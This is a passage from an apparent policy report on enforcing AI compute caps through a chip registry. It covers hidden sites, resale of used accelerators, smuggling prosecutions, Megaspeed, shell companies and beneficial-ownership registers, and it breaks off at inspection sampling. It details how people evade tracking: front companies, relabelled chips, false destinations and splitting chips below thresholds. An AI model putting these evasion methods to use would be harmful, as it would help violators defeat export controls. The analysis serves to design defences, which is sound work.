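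Even a large site can be hard to recognise. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside, though Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely. A government could also hide a site deliberately. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can fully rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100 equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

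Other records could narrow the search. Data centres need many specialised parts besides AI chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using their suppliers' documents to look for undeclared sites. Inspectors could then focus on addresses that have received such equipment but have no registered chips.

Small sites are much less of a problem when the registry is truthful. Mill Lane is below the 10-megawatt limit, so a satellite search might have missed it, but the regulator already had the address and needed the pictures only to confirm what was there.

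### Training across several sites

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that developers could spread training over sites too small to register, though they would need more chips in total. This makes a search for large buildings less reliable. If the registry includes small sites, a regulator that counts chips by owner has an advantage, because splitting chips among sites does not reduce the owner's total and the extra chips increase it.

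Searching for buildings would also waste inspectors' time on data centres without AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80 percent of data-centre electricity went to computing other than AI, and some of these sites may hold classified government systems that a state would not want foreigners to see.

The regulator would still need to do some searching, because a registry cannot reveal a cluster made of chips that were never entered. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden clusters to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed for a breach falls. But if the registry recorded every new chip and its later movements, the regulator would need to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began.

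## Resale and the used-chip market

A registry that records every new chip at the factory could still lose track of many when their owners resell them. The sales records of Nvidia, server makers and distributors usually end with the first company to install the chips, which can later sell them to anyone without telling Nvidia. A warranty claim may reveal a later owner, but many accelerators work for much longer than the warranty, which normally lasts three years according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025).

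### Who sells used accelerators

Large cloud companies are the main source of used chips, according to *Used GPUs for AI*, a survey of the market in early 2026 by the industry writer Philpot. When they install a new generation, they sell the old one directly or through firms that test, wipe and resell business equipment. Companies that close AI projects and some cryptocurrency miners also sell their hardware. Most buyers are smaller cloud companies that want to charge less than the large ones. Universities and firms in countries where new chips are scarce buy used ones too.

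Other chips come onto the market when a contract ends or a business fails. A leasing company gets its servers back at the end of a lease and can sell them. Lenders have accepted accelerators as collateral for large loans, including one of $2.3 billion to the cloud company CoreWeave in 2023. If a borrower stops paying, the lender can seize the chips and sell them, and if an operator goes bankrupt, a trustee may sell them to pay its creditors. These sales often leave good records, since lenders list their collateral and courts supervise bankruptcies, but the records don't cover what happens to the chips after the sale.

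Brokers and repair shops handle many of the chips between owners. In July 2026, Compute Exchange opened an online marketplace for used H100s and A100s (SiliconANGLE, *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs*, 2026). The company said requests ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips. It did not say how many of these became sales, but a single order of a few hundred H100s could exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Some sales are much less formal. Philpot mentions a used board for eight A100s listed on eBay.

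There seems to be no reliable figure for how many used accelerators change hands each year.

### Prices and useful life

Philpot estimates that a used server with eight H100s cost about $150,000 to $180,000 in early 2026. At that price, the 41 servers needed to reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days would cost between $6.2 million and $7.4 million. Older chips would not save money. An A100 has less than a third of an H100's speed, so a violator would need about 1,030 of them, which would cost about $8 million at Philpot's lowest listed price of $7,800 each.

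Accelerators hold their value well. *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin. ИИ-ускорители Nvidia B200 сейчас продаются дороже* (MPAK, 2026) reports figures from the price-tracking firm Silicon Data. Four years after its release, the H100 had lost less than half its original price. The A100 had fallen to about a quarter of its original price, while the B200 cost 58 percent more than at its launch about a year earlier. Owners who can get prices like these will sell old chips rather than scrap them, so a chip may have several owners.

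Companies disagree about how long chips remain useful. Philpot notes that Amazon depreciates some servers over five years, Meta over five and a half and CoreWeave over six. Microsoft withdrew its cloud machines based on Nvidia's V100 about seven and a half years after the chip's launch.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* gives reasons to doubt that old chips will stay useful for five or six years. Newer chips do much more work per watt, so the electricity for an H100 could eventually cost more than its output is worth. The article cited rents of $2.10 an hour for an H100 in December 2025. By October 2026, an index of transactions stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* also describes a surge in H100 rents in 2026. So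 far, rents have supported the longer estimates of chip lifespan.

A violator would have little reason to retire old chips. Electricity to run and cool 325 H100s for 90 days costs about $140,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a small fraction of the price of the chips. A registry would therefore have to track each chip until someone destroyed it, perhaps ten years after its first sale.

Princeton CITP points out that running used chips takes power, cooling, networking and skilled staff, so most buyers of large lots already run data centres. A registrar could watch these companies closely. However, a violator with 325 H100s could run them in an ordinary commercial building.

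### How one unreported sale breaks the chain

Suppose a fictional company, Elm Cloud, sells 60 servers, each with eight H100s, to a dealer called Fir Brokers. Fir splits the servers among three buyers and reports none of the sales.

| Event | Registered owner afterwards | Actual holders afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Elm sells 60 servers to Fir, and both report it | Fir, 60 | Fir, 60 |
| Fir sells 25 servers to Hazel, 20 to Juniper and 15 to Larch | Fir, 60 | Hazel, 25; Juniper, 20; Larch, 15 |
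| Maple buys all 25 of Hazel's servers and 16 of Juniper's | Fir, 60 | Maple, 41; Larch, 15; Juniper, 4 |
| Larch reports selling its 15 servers to a university | Fir, 60, with 15 in dispute | Maple, 41; university, 15; Juniper, 4 |

Maple now has 328 H100s, enough to break a 10^24 FLOP cap in 90 days, and the registry has no entry for Maple. The registrar discovers the problem only because Larch files an honest report, which does not match the registry's listing of Fir as the owner.

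The registrar can then ask Fir for its invoices. These would lead to Hazel and Juniper, whose own invoices would lead to Maple. If Fir has shut down or has destroyed its files, the registrar will know the identity numbers of the missing chips but not who bought them.

Later owners who want to comply cannot prove that the chips are theirs without papers from every earlier sale. If the registrar rejected entries without those papers, these owners would have a reason not to report their chips. If it accepted such entries without question, a smuggler could register stolen chips and make them look legitimate.

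Small gaps in reporting add up as chips are resold. If owners report 90 percent of resales, only about 73 percent of chips resold three times will have a complete history.

The chain is even easier to break if the registry identifies servers rather than chips, because a server's number doesn't help find chips that have been removed from it. In August 2025, Digitimes' *China reportedly turning to second-hand Nvidia A100, H100 GPUs after H20 ban* described large volumes of retired AI systems arriving in China from overseas. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* reported that companies there were removing the chips and building them into custom machines for running trained models.

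### Cars and guns

Governments already track other goods that people often resell, such as cars. Vehicle registration works well largely because buyer and seller both have a reason to report a sale. In California, the seller must notify the state within five days, and the buyer must apply for the transfer within ten. A seller who forgets may receive the new owner's parking fines, and a buyer who doesn't register the car cannot legally drive it on public roads, where police can check its license plate.

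Unlike cars, which police can check on public roads, chips stay inside a building, and an unregistered H100 works as well as a registered one. The closest substitute for a roadside check would be to forbid data centres that rent out space from connecting a customer's servers until the customer had registered the chips. That would stop many small buyers from using unregistered chips, but a violator with its own data centre could ignore the rule.

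US federal law bars the government from setting up a general register of gun owners, so police who recover a gun have to reconstruct its history. They send its serial number to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which asks the manufacturer which wholesaler or shop bought the gun. ATF then follows the sales to the shop that sold the gun to a member of the public. The shop keeps a form identifying that buyer. If the buyer later sells the gun privately, federal law does not require a record, though some states do.

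ATF identified a purchaser for about 77 percent of the 1.9 million guns traced in the United States from 2017 to 2021, according to its *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment*. That purchaser is normally the first retail buyer, who often no longer had the gun when police recovered it.

Investigators could probably trace more than 77 percent of accelerators to a first buyer, because only a few companies make them and those companies keep electronic records. But a regulator enforcing a compute cap would often need to find a missing chip from its serial number, whereas police tracing a gun already have the gun and need to find its buyer. Sales records would let the regulator follow the chip only as far as the last seller who kept them.

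### Used and repaired chips in China

The trade in restricted Nvidia chips in China shows how well a used-chip market can function without the maker's help. BNN Bloomberg describes one Shenzhen repair firm that said it fixed up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and another that said it could fix up to 200. Both mainly repaired H100s, which the United States had banned from sale in China before their launch. If these figures are right, the two firms could together repair twice as many chips in a month as a violator needs for a 90-day run to 10^24 FLOP.

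Repairing a chip costs much less than buying a new one. The first firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip, and the second charged about a tenth of the chip's original price. The first could test repaired chips in a room that holds 256 servers. Industry sources said a chip usually runs for two to five years before it needs repair. Buying, selling and repairing these chips is legal in China, so the firms can advertise on social media.

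Tougher enforcement in 2026 made the chips more expensive. Pan, Mo and Chen reported for Reuters in April that the price of a server with Nvidia's B300 chips had nearly doubled to about 7 million yuan ($1 million) as a smuggling crackdown reduced supply. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, drawing on Financial Times reporting, found that servers with the much older A100 had risen from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000. Strong demand and a Chinese customs block on legal imports also pushed prices up.

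The market stayed open, though. In late November, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported asking prices of up to $3.4 million per eight-chip server, five to six times the American price. The B300 is about as fast as the B200 at 16-bit arithmetic, so 18 of these servers could break a 10^24 cap in 90 days. At $3.4 million each, they would cost about $61 million, which a government or a leading AI company could easily afford.

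Even an accurate list of owners might not show who uses these chips. According to Pan and colleagues, many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books because they fear US sanctions.

### The Earthmade case

A recent American prosecution shows in more detail what records a diverted server can leave behind. On October 1, 2026, authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) lists charges of smuggling, conspiring to break export controls and conspiring to launder money. The details below are prosecutors' allegations.

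From 2023 to 2024, Lui and others allegedly bought servers from American manufacturers and shipped them to China through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, to which exports did not then require a licence. Kovar (2026) notes in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that Earthmade's website mainly offers servers based on Supermicro hardware, but that the Justice Department did not name the manufacturer.

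*San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026) describes several records that prosecutors cite:

- documents given to the manufacturers, which falsely named permitted users and destinations;
- a purchase order from January 2024 for 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million;
- a packing list for those servers, which showed that they contained chips needing a licence for China;
- payments to Earthmade of more than $176 million from two companies based in Malaysia between January and October 2024;
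- an email from March 2024, in which an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian official that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer based in China.

The paperwork described the hardware correctly but gave a false destination. Of these records, only the email directly connects the 27 servers to a buyer in China. It is unclear how investigators obtained it or what first made them suspicious. The grand jury returned the indictment in September 2026, two and a half years after the email.

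If each server held eight H100s, the single order contained 216 chips. At the same price per server, $300 million would buy about 8,500 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in under four days. A regulator that took two and a half years to find the chips would be far too late to prevent a breach.

The people involved could have entered the same false destination in a registry, but the registry would have given inspectors a list of identity numbers and an address to visit. If the allegations are true, inspectors visiting that address after March 2024 would have found the 27 servers missing.

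### Remedies for unrecorded resale

Sellers could be kept liable for a chip until the buyer registers it. This would work best on large cloud companies, leasing firms and banks, which have money to lose and sell many of the used chips. A bankrupt operator has little to lose, so the bankruptcy court could refuse to approve a sale until the buyer has registered the chips.

Lenders could help enforce the rule. Most American states record a car lender's claim on the vehicle's ownership document, which makes it hard for the borrower to sell the car secretly. If a chip registry recorded lenders' claims on chips, lenders would want the entries to be accurate. A determined buyer could avoid both the lenders and the registry by paying cash to a seller willing to break the law.

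Nvidia could also limit warranty repairs and software support to registered owners, but this is probably the easiest of the remedies for a violator to ignore. Legitimate cloud companies would take the loss of support seriously, because their customers expect reliable service. But many used H100s are already out of warranty, and anyone can download the basic software for running them. Nvidia already provides no support or repairs for restricted chips in China, and told the Financial Times that building data centres from smuggled ones is a "dead-end", according to Tom's Hardware. The repair trade and the high prices suggest that many buyers disagree.

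Licensing brokers, refurbishers and repair shops would make used chips easier to track. A licensed dealer would have to check each chip's number against the registry before accepting it, and report every sale. A dealer that failed to report a sale would risk its business, and a repair shop could recognise a missing chip when someone brought it in. A violator could still buy from unlicensed dealers, but would find it harder to collect hundreds of chips without attracting attention. The system would also need China's cooperation, since American licensing rules would not bind a workshop in Shenzhen.

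Finally, the first buyer of a chip could pay a deposit, which a licensed recycler would return to the last registered owner when the chip was destroyed. Norway has long used a similar scheme to encourage people to hand in old cars. A chip deposit would discourage owners from reporting working hardware as scrap, because they could reclaim the money only by handing the chip over.

A deposit would do little to prevent the sale of valuable chips to a violator. At the prices Ferreira reports, moving a B300 server from the United States to China could bring in at least $2.7 million before expenses, or about $340,000 per chip. That is nearly six times the fine of about $58,000 per chip that Fist and Grunewald's calculation implies. A deposit large enough to outweigh the profit would require an honest buyer to put down several times the price of the chip.

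## Shell companies and nominal buyers

Even if owners report every sale, a registry can name the wrong party. Suppose a new company, Rowan Trading, buys 41 servers containing 328 H100s and registers them on the day they arrive. The identity numbers match and the chips are at the declared address. But Spruce Capital paid for the servers and directs Rowan, and Willow AI has sole use of the chips. The registry entry is formally correct, but a regulator who searched the registry for Willow would find nothing.

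Under export controls, a hidden party usually matters because of its nationality or military ties. A regulator enforcing a compute cap worries instead about adding chips to the wrong total. A year-long training run to 10^24 FLOP needs 80 H100s. Ten companies with 40 each would all be under that limit, but whoever controlled them would have 400.

### Fronts, backers and users

The registered owner can differ from the party that matters in three ways.

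| Gap | Who the registry names | Who is missing | Records that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front company | A buyer with no real business | The customer it buys for | Bank transfers, tax returns, evidence of staff and premises |
| Undisclosed owner or backer | A working business | Whoever owns, finances or directs it | Share registers, loan agreements, deposits |
| Undisclosed user | The lawful owner | The company that rents the chips | Leases, cloud companies' customer records |

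One arrangement can involve more than one of these gaps, as Rowan's does. The gaps also differ legally. Someone who runs a front generally has to lie to the seller or to customs, but a company with a foreign parent or a secretive tenant may be breaking no rule, in which case the regulator has no false statement to look for.

### The Tampa and Los Angeles cases

Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, never took part in a property deal, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). An indictment accuses four people of using it as a front to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. As Fortune (2025) summarises the indictment, three of them found customers in China before placing orders through Janford and another American company.

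Prosecutors describe four attempted exports. Two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s. The indictment alleges that the defendants lied about where the chips were going, drew up fake contracts, and received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China.

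This operation was small by the industry's standards, but roughly large enough to break a strict cap on training compute. If each supercomputer held eight H100s and all four exports had succeeded, the chips could together have performed 10^24 FLOP in about 114 days.

In the Los Angeles case, authorities arrested two Chinese nationals in August 2025 and accused them of using a company in El Monte, California, to send chips worth tens of millions of dollars to China without licences, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach* (2025). The chips included H100s. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, $20 million would buy about 640 H100s, twice the number needed for a 90-day run to 10^24 FLOP.

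Export records listed at least 20 shipments from the company to freight firms in Singapore and Malaysia. When it announced the arrests, the Justice Department said those firms did not appear to have paid for the goods. The company had instead received money from businesses in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024. Agents who searched the defendants' phones said they found messages about sending chips to China through Malaysia.

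*Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that shipping papers naming Malaysia or Singapore as the destination looked valid when the equipment left the United States, because exports to those countries did not then need a licence. A freight firm is a poor choice for a chip's registered holder, since it moves goods for other people and seldom uses them. A registrar could refuse to list one as a chip's holder for more than a few weeks.

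### The Houston case

The Houston case is the only one of these four in which a guilty plea supports part of the account. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. They falsified shipping papers to disguise the goods and the recipients. More than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China helped pay for the scheme.

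The accusations against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, are unproven, and both pleaded not guilty, The Wire China reported. According to the complaint against Gong, straw purchasers, who buy goods in their own name for someone else, told sellers that the chips were for American customers or for countries that needed no licence. Workers at American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a non-existent company, and the export papers listed the goods as generic computer parts. Prosecutors accuse Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, of helping to organise inspections of the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics firm. They say he also discussed what story to tell after the authorities detained a shipment.

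The Wire China puts the total at around 7,000 chips, which it calls relatively small because leading AI companies train on hundreds of thousands. Still, 7,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over four days and 10^25 in six weeks.

A registry might have caught the straw purchases at a different point from customs. Export officers saw boxes that appeared to hold generic parts, and had to open them to learn otherwise. A registrar would have had records of the original sales to American customers, with identity numbers, and could have asked those customers to show the chips.

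### Thai companies as named buyers

In March 2026, US authorities charged three men over two large orders in which companies in Thailand appeared as the buyers. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that in October 2023 one of the men ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a Californian hardware company. Of these, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. He allegedly signed a certificate saying that the servers were not going there, and paid over $20 million towards the order in January 2024.

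Private companies stopped this sale before any servers shipped. During a compliance review, the defendant asked the hardware company to copy the two other men on the emails. The company replied that one of them had a business based in China, and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was among the recipients. The sale fell through after the chip manufacturer tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand.

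In April 2024, the same man approached the same hardware company about another 500 servers for a second Thai company and signed another certificate. That deal also failed. If each server with controlled chips held eight of them, the two orders together covered 8,800 chips.

The ordinary checks worked in this case, largely because the order was big enough for two companies to examine it closely. A buyer of 41 servers might have attracted less attention. The failed check also gave other sellers little information they could use, and the charges came about two years after the first order collapsed. A registry could require sellers to report orders they refuse after a failed check and the names of the people who placed them, so that those people could still be identified if they ordered under a new company name.

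### Payments and delays

The evidence in these cases came more from payments and messages than from sales paperwork. Prosecutors cite payments from China in the Tampa, Houston and Los Angeles cases. In the Thai case they quote group chats, including one in which a defendant admitted faking company material that a supplier wanted.

An entry in a chip registry would normally contain neither kind of evidence. The registrar could ask who paid for each purchase and, if the law allowed, check the answer against the buyer's bank records. It would find many innocent mismatches, since parent companies, lenders and leasing firms often pay for hardware that somebody else will hold. But a payment from a company with no stated role in the purchase would be a good reason to ask questions.

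As in the Earthmade case, investigators were slow compared with the length of a training run. The alleged Tampa conspiracy began in September 2023, and the arrests came in November 2025. The Houston case moved faster, with a guilty plea within five months of the last export. These cases include only schemes that investigators found, so they don't show how often fronts succeed.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, is a much larger and less settled case. It denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. US authorities had not announced any charges as of December 1, 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

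Megaspeed dates from 2023, when it split from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors. It soon bought $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, mostly through the American subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, which summarises an investigation by The New York Times. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that journalists who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office found two employees. A company that rents space in other firms' data centres does not need many staff at head office, so it is hard to tell from its premises whether it is a front or a lean business.

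Bloomberg used customs records to work out how much Megaspeed had bought. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026), the company has reportedly bought $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 accelerators. If those are on average as fast as an H100, it bought over 400 times as many chips as a violator would need to reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

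Some of the money came from China's largest technology companies. Reuters reviewed records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in all (*Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several of the biggest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, including a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. At about $3.5 million each, these systems are probably racks of 72 chips, in which case the order covered nearly 32,000 chips.

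Both entries were amendments to an agreement to supply computing power, under which Apex would use chips in overseas data centres without buying them. US rules at the time did not fully cover such arrangements. The records do not show any hardware reaching China. They name Apex, whose parent is Alibaba, as the customer, but do not identify the final users. Alibaba could in principle have used the capacity itself or passed it on, so even with Megaspeed's own contract files, a regulator could not tell who was training models on the chips.

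On November 23, 2026, the US government put Megaspeed and Apex on its trade blacklist over concerns that they might divert advanced computing equipment to unauthorised users. Alibaba disputes the decision and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

Two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). That link does not establish that the chips came from Megaspeed. An inspector could settle the question by reading the chips' identity numbers and looking up their last declared owner in a registry, but American inspectors would need China's permission to enter.

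The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department gave a timeline in a joint statement on November 17. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed to check how it was using the chips, and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

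By this account, officials asked the manufacturer for its sales records at least five months after they opened the case, and about two years after the company was created. A standing registry would have had the records from the start. Cooperation between governments was also uneven. Public Trust Tracker reports that Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and received "limited information or assistance".

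### Nvidia as a record-keeper

A chip registry would rely heavily on what manufacturers report, so Nvidia's handling of Megaspeed is a useful test. Nvidia approved the company as a partner within four days of its creation, Free Malaysia Today reports, and Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia later gave US officials a figure for the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, and that Bloomberg found the figure was 50,000 too low. Those 50,000 chips are more than a third of the reported total, and about 150 times the number of H100s needed for a 90-day training run of 10^24 FLOP. The error was in indirect sales, for which Nvidia relies on what server makers and distributors tell it.

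Nvidia also checked where the chips were, and in mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that everything was in the right place. A month later it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips they held. Nvidia had also told the US government that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they held none of Megaspeed's equipment. Nvidia would not discuss this with Bloomberg.

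The "no sell" listing did not end the deliveries either. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after the listing. Nvidia says its ban covered all sales and shipments and is still in place, and that Commerce has since allowed it to send parts and replacements. Server makers or distributors may already have had the chips, but nobody has published a full account. If each chip runs at roughly the speed of a B200, 17,544 of them could perform 10^24 FLOP in under 18 hours.

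Outsiders found both discrepancies by comparing Nvidia's account with customs data, which Nvidia did not control. This is a strong argument for requiring separate reports from server makers, importers and data centres rather than treating a manufacturer's ledger as the registry.

Nvidia also had a conflict of interest. Stanciuc reports that it earned a great deal from Megaspeed, and that its board opened an independent investigation after chief executive Jensen Huang admitted a personal relationship with Alice Huang. Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026 and returned 11 days later. At the end of the month, Nvidia announced a new compliance officer position, reporting to both the chief executive and the board. An officer who answers partly to the chief executive may find it hard to question the company's largest customers. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the congressional investigations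 and that its policy is to comply with export controls.

### Chinese-owned firms in the United States

Megaspeed was a foreign buyer, which gave American officials a reason to look at it, but CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found Chinese ownership behind at least two Nvidia customers in California. Both are working businesses, and CBS did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing.

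RiCloud AI is a data-centre company in San Jose. Faisal (2026), in *CBS Investigation*, summarises what reporters learned about it from corporate filings and court records. Nvidia classes its sales to RiCloud as domestic, but RiCloud's parent, Yuxing InfoTech, has its headquarters in Shenzhen and its shares trade in Hong Kong. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after it was incorporated.

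The other is Aivres, the server maker that supplied Megaspeed. It used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent, which the US government blacklisted in March 2023. Aivres is not on the blacklist. Between April 2024 and February 2026, it exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, including around $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. Chinese customers including ByteDance and Alibaba ultimately used those servers, according to Asia Times, citing The New York Times. Nvidia told Reuters that it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

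This ownership was fairly easy to discover, since Yuxing is a listed company and Aivres once had its parent's name. But a seller could correctly record the buyer's location as San Jose, California, and classify the sale as domestic. The duty to trace a buyer's ultimate parent generally applies only to exports.

A second CBS News report, *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026), describes a Southeast Asian company that Nvidia calls a core strategic partner. The Chinese government owns part of the company, which works with four blacklisted Chinese entities. Partial ownership is harder to record than a parent company, because a registry needs a rule for how large a share counts as control.

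Chinese ownership would not itself violate a compute cap. It would matter if the regulator attributed RiCloud's chips to RiCloud alone and missed other chips its parent controlled, or if the parent was in a country outside the agreement.

### Lawful owners with undisclosed tenants

RiCloud also shows how a lease can separate the owner of chips from their user. Faisal reports that in 2026 it signed a $120 million agreement to lease 300 servers with B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky. Several other companies have also moved into AI from unlikely businesses. At eight chips per server, the lease covers 2,400 accelerators, about 17 times as many as a violator would need to break a 10^24 cap in 90 days. A registry of owners would list RiCloud, but a regulator would have no reason to hear of Agencia Comercial Spirits or any customers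 it might have.

In another case, journalists identified the user. INF Tech, a Shanghai company that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips run by a company in Jakarta. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal. The chips came from Aivres, a Chinese-owned server maker in California, so a full history would list Aivres, then the Indonesian owner, then the Chinese tenant. At B200 speed, the chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than six days.

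The November 2026 rule requires a licence for many arrangements of this size when the tenant is Chinese, but a compute cap would have to cover tenants of any nationality.

### Registers of beneficial owners

Many countries try to keep registers of companies' beneficial owners, usually defined as anyone who holds more than about 25 percent of a company's shares or votes or who controls it in some other way. A chip registrar could use such a register to add together the chips held by companies with the same owner.

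Britain has one of the longest-running public registers of beneficial owners, opened in 2016, but for years the agency in charge, Companies House, accepted most filings without checking them. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found about 4,000 listed owners whose recorded age was under two. More than 335,000 companies said they had no beneficial owner, which can be true if nobody holds a large enough share. Britain began requiring owners to verify their identities in November 2025. This should remove the false entries for infants, but a real person can pass an identity check and still be acting for somebody else.

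A British register of foreign companies that own property had a different weakness. Advani, Poux and colleagues (2023), in *Catch Me If You Can*, found that useful information on the beneficial owners was missing or closed to the public for about 70 percent of the properties held through overseas shell companies. Most of the gaps came from how the law was written, notably its treatment of trusts, rather than from owners ignoring it. Drafting would matter as much as enforcement for a chip registry, because owners could take advantage of a similar exemption.

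Access to ownership registers also varies. In 2022 the European Union's top court struck down on privacy grounds a rule that gave the general public access to member states' registers. Singapore has kept a central register since 2020, but only public officials can consult it. An American regulator who wanted to know who owned or controlled Megaspeed would have had to ask the Singaporean authorities.

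The United States adopted beneficial ownership reporting late and has largely abandoned it. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, and reporting began in January 2024. Most small companies had to give the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) the name, birth date, address and identity document number of anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the company or had substantial control over it. Officials expected more than 32 million companies to report. Lawsuits repeatedly interrupted the programme, and in March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving only foreign companies registered to do business there. The exemption removed over 99 percent of the companies the law had covered, including any Florida or California company that might buy chips.

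Even an accurate register would have been of limited use in the cases above.

| Case | What an accurate register would show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | The two defendants who, prosecutors say, owned it | The customers in China |
| Thai companies | Their owners | Whether they really wanted the servers |
| RiCloud AI | The people who control it through its Chinese parent | The users of the servers it leases |
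| Megaspeed | Its large shareholders | Customers who financed the chips with deposits |

Janford is the clearest example of the limits of ownership registers. Prosecutors say that two of the defendants owned and controlled it, so an honest filing would have named them without revealing the alleged lie, which was about the company's purpose. Registers of beneficial owners work best against undisclosed owners, and even then a 25 percent threshold would miss five partners with 20 percent each, unless officials could show that they acted together.

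### What a chip registry could add

A chip registry could require more disclosure than a general company register does. For any purchase above a modest size, it could require the buyer to name whoever paid, whoever has the right to use the chips and whoever can direct their sale. A large deposit from a future customer would then appear in the registry as a claim on the chips. Apex's $2.12 billion would have been visible even though Apex owned no part of Megaspeed. The registry could also set a lower threshold for disclosing owners, perhaps 10 percent, because there are far fewer owners of large clusters than there are companies.

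The registrar could treat companies as one owner under the cap if they shared a payer, a director or a user. This would catch the ten companies with 40 chips each if they paid from the same account. But it would also group together many unrelated firms that borrowed from the same bank, so officials would need to check the matches by hand.

New companies deserve extra scrutiny. Megaspeed was four days old when Nvidia approved it, and RiCloud was about ten weeks old. A registrar could require a visit and a check of the source of funds before a company in its first year received, say, 80 or more H100 equivalents. Legitimate developers would complain about the delay, and with some reason, because large AI projects often use a new company set up for one site. They could avoid most of the delay if an established parent company accepted liability for the chips.

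Buyers could still lie, but each extra question would require another person or company to lie consistently, and would give prosecutors another statement to compare with bank records. The method is weakest against governments, because a state that wanted to break a cap could give its front company real staff, premises and money, and record the false owner in its own company register.

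## False inventories and the limits of inspection

A registry can list the correct owner and address but the wrong inventory, as the Earthmade case suggests. Checking the inventory requires someone to visit the address and look for the chips.

Counting every chip at a large site is slow and disruptive, since 100,000 H100s fill 12,500 servers. Inspectors can instead check a random sample and calculate how likely it is to reveal a mismatch with the inventory.

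### How many chips to check

A short approximation gives the size of the sample:

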